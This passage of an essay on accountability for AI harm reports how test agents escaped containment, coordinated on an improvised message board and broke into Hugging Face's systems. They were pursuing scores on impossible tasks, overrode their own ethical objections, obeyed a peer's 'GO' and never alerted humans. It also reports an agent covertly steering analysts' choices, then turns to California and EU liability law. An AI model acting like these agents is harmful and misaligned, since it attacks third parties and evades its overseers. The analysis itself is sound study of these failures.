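It would be unfair to treat every vague instruction this way, because people also give broad goals to agents, human or artificial, when they don't have time to spell out every step. Most of them would be dismayed to learn that the agent had cheated. Others don't notice how much they have handed over. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 expert analysts worked on a policy recommendation with an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options at each of four decisions. The analysts followed its preference 86% of the time.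 More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. They were not looking for somebody to blame, and nothing suggests that they wanted to be ignorant of the agent's influence.

We can distinguish the landlord from the analysts by what each would have done with the missing information. The analysts might well have checked the agent's reasoning more closely if someone had warned them about its preferences, while the landlord had the reports and turned them off.

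## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI hoped they would, so its case differs from that of the landlord who turned off his agent's reports. But OpenAI's staff had already seen several warnings and had let the tests continue.

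Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and writing. OpenAI chose the dates they covered, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Outsiders have therefore checked a good deal of the agents' conduct but much less of the managers'.

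### From the first warning to the shutdown

The agents got outside their test environment and onto the internet, and from there into Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, events went as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
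| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal system | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked that system out, and staff found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it | Repaired the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
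| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents | Stopped the tests, recognised the link and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its role publicly |
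| 23–29 July | | Shut down the research models, including one version it had missed |

The break-in came about six weeks after the first warning. A week after it ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind it. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Dubach (2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets, which appeared related to tests like the one they were taking. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also misused an account at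 another company and a server that someone had rented from a third company. Criminals with the same access might have done more damage, but Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in without knowing who was responsible or what they wanted.

OpenAI then paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It isolated its test environments more strictly and now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

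### What the agents were asked to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a particular program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to the instructions, any other method would fail, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face was disobeying them rather than interpreting a vague goal too freely.

But many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaws were useless for breaking in, which the test's designers had not realised. METR cites an estimate that this applied to 30–40% of the programs. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model, to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also gave some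 agents large enough budgets to run for days.

Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded from it that a scorer would check how they got each answer. Many joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

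### Whether the agents registered a wrong

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which gives unusually direct evidence on step 2, the claim that AI systems have no moral understanding. METR found that agents often described the attack as outside their task and sometimes as unethical, but very rarely changed what they did as a result. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack.

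Most of the objections METR and OpenAI quote are about permission. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote, meaning Hugging Face's systems. This treats the rule against breaking in like the school rule about raising a hand, which no longer applies if the teacher says so. Another agent's reasoning fits this reading. It had objected to "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Then an agent with no more authority posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

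Some agents behaved better. A few learned of the attack from the message board, called it unethical and declined to take part. One that had gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines did neither because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials. Another proposed to the others that they send a researcher a single polite email asking for access to a private dataset. An agent vetoed the idea, partly because the researcher probably would not want to be contacted, and nobody sent the email. This was a strange thing to object to during a break-in, but the agent was considering another person's wishes, and its objection changed what the group did.

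None of the agents tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to report, and did not look for one.

These findings call for caution, partly because the investigators had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents to search it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says the search agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR's finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is based on scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts. What a model writes may also leave out what determined its action, as earlier experiments on model explanations found.

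Still, an agent that writes "clearly unethical" has produced the right label. In Lazar's terms, many of the agents had some analytical competence but seldom the practical competence to act on it. There is much less evidence about whether they understood why the break-in was wrong. Hardly any of the published reasoning concerns the people at Hugging Face who would have to deal with it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model, so it would also be a mistake to treat those who refused as individuals with better characters. We learn something about an employee who refuses to join a fraud when nine others go along, but if one copy in ten refuses, we mostly learn how often the model refuses in those circumstances.

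OpenAI later repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that these could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Libert and colleagues similarly found that rewording a job's instructions could reverse a model's decisions. A model whose restraint depends so heavily on its setup probably lacks moral competence in the demanding sense, and OpenAI chose that setup.

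### What OpenAI could foresee

OpenAI did not predict the attack on Hugging Face, and probably nobody could have. But it had built controls around its test environments to address, among other risks, "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity", the kind of activity that occurred in the attack. It also knew that models cheat on tests, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's summary cites an example from ten years earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

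The number of agents made trouble more likely. METR says that OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of them. Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding its own way out. The chance that none would succeed is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 14%, which leaves an 86% chance of at least one escape. If the agent that got out could tell the others how, they could escape too.

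The agents' cooperation is the part of the incident that OpenAI could most plausibly call unforeseeable. The company describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. This might have been a fair excuse in early May, but it no longer was by the end of June, because OpenAI's own staff had by then seen agents communicate and reach the internet, and had linked the June alert to the message board.

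Learning does little to excuse OpenAI here. As far as the reports show, the research model's weights did not change during the test. OpenAI had trained the model in May and June, while agents in training were using the first message board and reaching the internet. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that attempts to probe forbidden areas had become more common and that training had reinforced them. This learning happened before the test, when OpenAI could have checked for it.

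The other part happened during the test. The message board worked as a shared memory, so an agent that started on 11 July could use what others had discovered on 8 July. The group became more capable by the hour without any change to the model. Such a system is hard to predict, as step 5 of the argument about machines says, and a safety check on a single agent would have missed much of what the group could do. But OpenAI had known about an earlier message board for weeks before this one appeared.

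### Who could have stopped it

The on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June could have recommended stopping the test, and whoever approved the restart on 7 July could have waited. Neither decision was obviously reckless. Before the restart, engineers had fixed the weakness the agents had used, withdrawn their credentials and rebuilt the damaged system. The agents then found flaws nobody had known about. But the test had just shown agents searching for new flaws, so OpenAI had little reason to think that fixing the old ones would be enough. Waiting would have delayed the results of an internal test.

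OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning and raises an alarm. It was already using this software on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation with hindsight. Even so, much of the reasoning was explicit, and an ordinary monitor might have been expected to notice an agent writing that it was attacking a third party.

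There was a good reason to remove some safeguards, since a company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to see what it does when nothing makes it refuse. But this doesn't justify leaving the monitor off. A monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person would not have lowered any agent's score unless someone then had to step in.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not appreciate the message board's significance in early July. This may well be true, but others at the company had seen the board in May and again in June. The leaders' ignorance should not excuse the company, because that would give companies a reason to keep their departments from sharing information. A company that runs hacking tests on this scale should make sure that a report of agents getting out reaches the people who decide whether to continue. Axios'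 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's own report shows that it "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

The on-call staff gave the advice and can fairly be asked why, but they did not decide to run the tests without the monitor. OpenAI later promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. It would be easy to put all the blame on the on-call staff, which would make them what Elish might call a moral crumple zone. In Tempe, the most visible person was the only one to answer in a criminal court. Nobody outside OpenAI can name the people who made the main decisions in this case, including the person who approved the restart, and the public still does not know what that person had been told.

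### "Rogue" and "misaligned"

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, used what became the standard phrase, "going rogue". Fortune (2026) later called such language convenient for AI companies, because people who believe the agents acted by themselves may think less about the humans responsible. Throughout its account, OpenAI uses a more technical word, "misaligned", for a model whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended.

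Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case against both words in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions and do not reflect any intent or knowledge of its own. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that investigators who start with why the model behaved as it did "risk building the company's defense for it", since the company can then present the incident as new and unforeseeable. They want investigators to start with what managers knew and decided, and they give a 64-day timeline from the first warning to the shutdown of the last model.

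The sequence is damning, but it needs two corrections. The 64 days run until 29 July, when OpenAI shut down a leftover version of the model, but it had begun stopping the tests ten days earlier. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the 1,200 agents and their 70,000 messages under the alert of 27 June, which makes it look as though staff saw all that and did nothing. METR counted them on the later board, between 8 and 13 July. Staff probably had much less in front of them in June.

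Their worry about language has some support from Carro and Lagnado's study, in which participants blamed users less when the AI had chosen to hack by itself. But they did not excuse a careless developer as readily, so people can apparently believe that a machine chose to do something and still blame whoever let it.

"Rogue" is a bad word for what happened because it suggests that loyal agents turned on their makers. These agents were doing what their training had encouraged, which was to pursue a passing score by whatever route they could find. "Misaligned" seems to me more defensible, or at least less misleading. It describes a fault in the agents, and that no more excuses the developer than calling a car's brakes defective excuses the manufacturer. The word becomes evasive only if the account describes the fault and never says who is responsible for it.

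There are also good reasons to describe the agents' behaviour in detail. The most important one for accountability is that their earlier behaviour made the break-in foreseeable. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this themselves, because their case against the managers begins with what an agent did in May. The NTSB's close study of the software in the Tempe crash made Uber look worse, because it led back to the company's design decisions. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar asks for descriptions closer to the NTSB's style, without phrases such as "giddy with excitement". He thinks the incident was more a problem of systems than of alignment.

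Engineers also need the description to prevent a repeat. Better barriers might have kept these agents in, but a model that responds to an impossible task by looking for someone else's systems to break into will be dangerous wherever the barriers are weaker. Anthropic, a rival developer, has reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Investigators who looked only at OpenAI's management might conclude that a better-run company had nothing to worry about. One of METR's investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

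SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* compares OpenAI to a dog owner. If your dog bites someone, you are responsible, even if it has never bitten anyone before. A more lenient rule would hold owners liable only if they knew the dog was dangerous, but OpenAI would do badly under that rule too, because its agents had already escaped containment twice. Even under the stricter rule, a company has to know how its agents tend to behave to decide how tightly to contain them.

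### The inquiries

So far the authorities have mostly been collecting evidence. By mid-August more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the office served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, around the beginning of October. Shortly before that, press reports suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, has also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging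 Face hack* (2026).

Nguyen and colleagues, writing on 3 November, also list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee and by the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. None of these bodies appears to have made a finding of fault.

OpenAI has admitted the dates of the warnings, the advice not to stop the test, the restart and the missing monitor. Whether these amount to negligence is for a court or regulator to decide. Nguyen and colleagues find it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. That would be serious if OpenAI fired them for raising the alarms, but the firings alone do not establish this.

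LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists further incidents that OpenAI has admitted since July, including agents that broke into a non-public Australian government portal and others that took over a German wiki to exchange messages. More incidents may still come out. Each one makes it harder for any developer to claim that it could not have expected a similar one.

Criminal law fits the case poorly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), written a few months before the break-in, considers an agent that commits a crime to reach a lawful goal. The agent cannot have a guilty mind in law, and the person who gave it the goal may not have had one either. An article in Tech Policy Press describes the break-in as "a crime in substance but not in law" and proposes a new offence for companies. This resembles one of Matthias's responsibility gaps, but it is limited to criminal law, since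 a company can be negligent without intending any harm.

A court also might not have to understand the model. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that without examining the car's data. She thinks AI developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share. In this case OpenAI built the models, ran the test and decided to restart it, so there was no customer to share responsibility with. In April, three months before the break-in, OpenAI backed a state bill to limit AI developers' liability for catastrophic harm, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports.

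## Two laws on harm by AI: California's of 2025 and the European Union's of 2024

The inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in will mostly apply laws written before AI agents existed. California and the European Union had already passed newer ones, and both had to address the excuse of Matthias's lift manufacturer, that the company owes nothing because the machine changed its own behaviour. California forbids defendants to use this excuse in civil lawsuits. The EU makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless, and a product's learning after the sale seldom exempts them.

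### One forbidden defence

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers the company that trained a model, the business that adapted it and the shop that used it on its website. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

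Under AB 316, a defendant may not use an AI's autonomy as an excuse, even if the AI did act autonomously. The law leaves open that AI can do so, since it defines AI as a system that varies in its level of autonomy.

AB 316 stops a company from arguing that its AI was an independent cause of harm. Suppose, in a case without AI, that a builder leaves a trench unfenced and a stranger pushes someone into it. The builder was careless, but can argue that the stranger's act was an independent cause, which broke the causal link between the missing fence and the injury. A company might try to argue the same about its AI's actions. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers' final vote, gives the example of a hypothetical firm, XYZ Corp., that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips recommended tests and never properly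 checks how the software handles construction zones. A car then meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, XYZ can't argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause.

In a negligence case, the ban therefore matters mostly to companies that were careless. If XYZ had tested its software properly, the pedestrian could not have shown negligence, and XYZ would not have needed to blame the software.

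### Why California acted before any court had to

The legislature accepted much of step 5 of the argument about machines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) begins by granting that learning systems can behave in ways their developers could not foresee, and that courts may struggle as a result. But the committee did not go on to step 6. It regarded AI systems as tools, so the only question in a lawsuit is which humans or companies should be responsible.

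The committee's main argument was practical. It asked what recourse injured people would have if a company could blame its AI. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor, points out that AI has no insurance and no bank account. The sponsors and the bill's author were particularly worried about chatbots and social media. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Krell, refers to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

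Nobody seems to have won a case with the forbidden defence, in California or anywhere else. The final Assembly analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive", and the privacy committee thought the defence would probably have failed anyway. The sponsors answered that litigation is slow. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner store. A one-sentence statute is quicker, but if the defence was bound to fail, the statute changed less than its supporters suggested or its opponents feared.

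### An airline and its chatbot

The legislature's main example came from Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot answered that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even after travelling. This was wrong; according to a page linked in the same answer, the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

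Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided for the passenger. The airline owed its customers reasonable care to make sure that what it told them was accurate, and it had not taken that care with the chatbot. Nor should customers have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have lost ten dollars.)

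In the best-known passage, Rivers addressed Air Canada's claim that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. He wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

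California's lawmakers read too much into this case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes a news report in which the airline calls the chatbot a separate legal entity, but in the decision those words are Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline never explained. Taken literally, the argument would also have excused Air Canada for its human staff's mistakes, so it had little to do with autonomy. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and nothing in the decision suggests that the chatbot was learning.

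*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a comment by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, suggests a better defence. The airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. This defence might also have failed, but AB 316 would have allowed it.

### How unpredictability can return

The technology industry's first objection was that AB 316 would make companies pay for any harm associated with AI, even if they weren't at fault. TechNet, a network of technology executives, said the bill risked "imposing a strict liability". The objection was weak because the bill removed only one excuse, and an injured person would still have to prove carelessness, as the privacy committee said at the time. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that lawmakers were deciding what defendants could not argue before anyone had settled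 when people could sue. That is a fair description of the bill, but it hardly shows that the forbidden excuse was a good one.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce jointly raised a better objection, fearing that courts would read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to whether the company could have foreseen the harm. On 2 September 2025 the Senate added a clause to address this. The clause was meant to clarify how the bill affects other defences and evidence, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

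A company can therefore still use unpredictability as a defence in another form. XYZ cannot argue that the software caused the crash by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have thought to test for such a road closure. The same expert testimony about how the software learned to treat a closure as open road could support both arguments. A judge will have to tell the jury which one it may consider.

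The California Assembly's final analysis of the bill is inconsistent about foreseeability. It still contains an older sentence saying that the bill is meant to foreclose the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but it also explains that the bill does not affect evidence of foreseeability. A court will probably follow the wording of the law, which is clear on this point.

The amendment seems right to me, because the argument about who caused the harm is separate from the argument about what the company should have known, and negligence depends on the second. XYZ would probably lose that second argument, since road closures are common and it skipped the tests. A company can win it only if it took reasonable care or if even the kind of harm was unforeseeable.

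A company also needs evidence to win. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a law firm's advice to businesses, recommends keeping records of tests, monitoring, human oversight and changes to the model. To have such records, a company has to do much of what a careful company would do anyway. The firm warns that a business that uses someone else's AI can't argue that the AI acted autonomously either, however little it knows about how the system works. It can try to get the supplier to agree in the contract to cover its losses.

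AB 316 sets no rule for dividing fault between the supplier and the business. But juries already divide fault, as one did between a driver and a carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### What courts have done so far

No published ruling appears to have applied AB 316 by early December 2026. The law could come up in San Francisco, where a court has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, among other things. OpenAI may prefer to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, as it has in Florida. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a woman's claim there that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at a university, and OpenAI's reply that it could not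 have known what the gunman planned. That defence relies on the unpredictability of the user rather than the machine, so AB 316 would not bar it in California.

Other American courts have let cases about chatbots go ahead without any such statute. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false statements by its chatbot Bard, including accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this first stage on ordinary precedents. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the chatbot against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. In May 2025 another court refused to dismiss a strict liability claim against Character.AI, whose chatbots a 14-year-old boy had used before he killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as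 a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company had argued that such claims apply only to tangible goods, not software. Neither decision settles whether the company has to pay.

Delaware might also offer a new way around AB 316. Less than two weeks before the Starbuck ruling, officials there presented a plan to give legal personhood to companies that AI runs autonomously. If such a company harmed someone, its founders could argue that a separate legal person was responsible, just as the shareholders of any company can. AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI, but probably not from blaming a company. Unlike an AI system, the company could have its own money to pay damages, though perhaps not much.

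### Europe's rule for products that keep learning

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. A directive requires EU member states to change their own laws, in this case by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service on or after that date, so they do not yet cover anything. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

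The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The definition of a product now expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. Manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract or reduce it because a third party also contributed to the harm. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault.

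A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must consider how the product is affected by any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after it goes on the market. This does not make every learning product defective. But according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. This weighs against an argument a manufacturer might make, that people who buy a learning machine should expect some unexpected behaviour.

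Manufacturers could also have avoided liability for what a product learned after it was sold. Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer does not have to pay if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This makes sense for a bicycle whose brakes the owner later damages. But the harmful behaviour of a learning machine nearly always develops after the sale, so its maker could routinely use this defence.

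Article 11(2) closes most of this gap. The manufacturer can't use the excuse if the defect is due to software, or to a missing update needed for safety, as long as these were within its control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control simply by being able to supply updates, as makers of most connected products can. Because they can correct a machine remotely, they are liable for what it becomes. Matthias thought that learning takes control away from the manufacturer, but under the directive, control depends on whether the manufacturer could still step in.

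Opaque systems also make it hard to prove a claim. If the injured person has made the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form people can understand. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the harm even after disclosure, Article 10(4) requires the court to presume either or both, provided the injured person shows that they are likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

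These EU rules deal with opacity better than California's AB 316, which gives no special help to a plaintiff who can't work out why the software failed.

### The defect nobody could have discovered

Unpredictability can still be a defence in Europe too, under Article 11(1)(e). A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence.

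This defence is narrower than a claim that the machine was unpredictable. It depends on what scientific knowledge made it possible to discover, not on what the company knew, so a company gains nothing by skipping tests. The company has to prove the defence, while in California the injured person has to prove that the company was negligent. The defect itself must have been undiscoverable, not just the particular accident. The defence would therefore not have helped Matthias's lift company, which could have discovered the long waits in a simulation.

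If the manufacturer can still update a product, the relevant period seems to continue after the sale. A defect that nobody could have found in January may be obvious by June, when accident reports arrive. A company that then sends no update would have trouble defending itself on the ground that nobody could have found the defect in January.

Member states can exclude this defence by keeping existing laws that hold manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. They can also introduce new laws of this kind for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it. A legislature that wanted to deny the defence to manufacturers of learning machines could try to introduce such a law.

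### Which kinds of damage count

The directive is strict about fault but selective about harm. Only natural persons can suffer the damage it covers, and it covers these kinds:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

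Compensation includes financial losses that follow from such damage, like wages lost during a hospital stay, and pain and suffering if national law allows it. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on the market, which could matter for machines that keep learning for longer than that.

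Much of the harm in the earlier cases falls outside this list. The executive lost a business opportunity and Moffatt overpaid for two flights, but neither loss resulted from injury or property damage. The people Tay insulted would need a medical diagnosis. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company. All of them might still have a claim under other laws, but would usually have to prove fault or a broken contract. AB 316 has no such list. It applies to any civil action over harm by AI, and so to nearly every kind of harm, but it provides much less than the EU law does for the few kinds it covers.

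### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for the remaining cases, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue on the basis of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

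On 22 October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued about bringing back the withdrawn directive. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal by saying that national governments' reluctance had left no prospect of an agreement. He added that the revised product rules and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already cover some aspects of liability. Socialists and Greens wanted the directive back, but Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, thought they were out of touch with reality because European developers were already falling behind American and Chinese ones.

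Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes in your house, we call it dangerous junk and make the manufacturer pay, and she asked why AI companies should get away with it. The directive of 2024 treats software much like a phone charger, so AI companies will soon be liable for injuries too. Her comparison works better for the harms that the directive leaves out. She also wants a law that covers the testing and development of AI, which would be relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked.

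*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, repeatedly said in October that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act, disagrees. He points out that a fine punishes a company without compensating anyone, and that people still face the old difficulties in proving fault and causation. He is clearly right on this point, because the act may prevent some harm but does not compensate people for the harm that happens anyway. It is harder to say whether the withdrawn proposal was the best way to fill this gap, since people would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

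### A robot dog under both laws

Besides the lift, Matthias gives the example of a robot dog that learns a faster gait and injures a child. We can apply both laws to this case by inventing some details. Suppose the dog weighs 10 kilograms and leaves the factory walking at half a metre per second. At home it tries small changes in how it moves its legs and keeps the ones that make it faster. After three months it runs at 1.5 metres per second and knocks over a four-year-old visitor, who breaks her wrist.

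The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so at three times the speed the dog hits nine times as hard:

½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25 joules at first, and ½ × 10 × 1.5² = 11.25 joules after three months.

The energy in the first case is about that of a full one-litre bottle after a fall of 13 centimetres, and in the second, after a fall of a little over a metre. No engineer chose the new gait, and probably none could have described it in advance. But the company built a program to look for faster gaits, so it could expect the dog to get faster and could work out what a faster dog would do to a small child.

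In California, the girl's parents could sue the manufacturer for negligence. Under AB 316, the company may not plead that the dog changed its gait autonomously. It may plead that nobody could have foreseen the injury, but this will probably fail, because a speed limit that the learning couldn't alter would have been an obvious precaution. The family that owns the dog "used" AI, so they can't plead the dog's autonomy either. They would owe compensation only if they had been careless, for instance if they had seen the dog racing about and still let it loose among toddlers. The parents could also bring a strict liability claim for a defective product. Character.AI's argument about tangible goods would not help the manufacturer, because a robot dog is tangible.

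In an EU country, the parents would not need to discuss carelessness. A broken wrist is a personal injury, and most people would expect a toy not to knock children over. The company could say that the dog was slow and safe when it left the factory. If the company can send the dog updates, Article 11(2) rules out this defence. If it can't, the parents can argue instead that the dog was defective from the start because it could learn to run at any speed its motors allowed. If they can't show how the gait developed, they can ask for the company's records and, if those are too technical to settle the matter, rely on the presumption.

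The two laws can come apart if the company was more careful. The table shows how courts would probably decide three versions of the case:

| The robot dog | California, negligence claim | EU country, under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Has no speed limit | The company pays | The company pays |
| Keeps to a speed limit but learns to cut corners, and hits a child behind a door; only a few specialists knew of such behaviour | The company may not have to pay, if a reasonable toy maker would not have known | The company pays, because the defect was discoverable |
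| Goes wrong in a way that no expert could have discovered | The company does not pay | The company does not pay if it can prove this, unless national law has removed the defence |

The middle version is probably the most realistic for a company that tries to be careful. In that version, strict liability adds a duty to pay for the wrist injury even though the company did what one could reasonably ask of it.

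### Paying without being to blame

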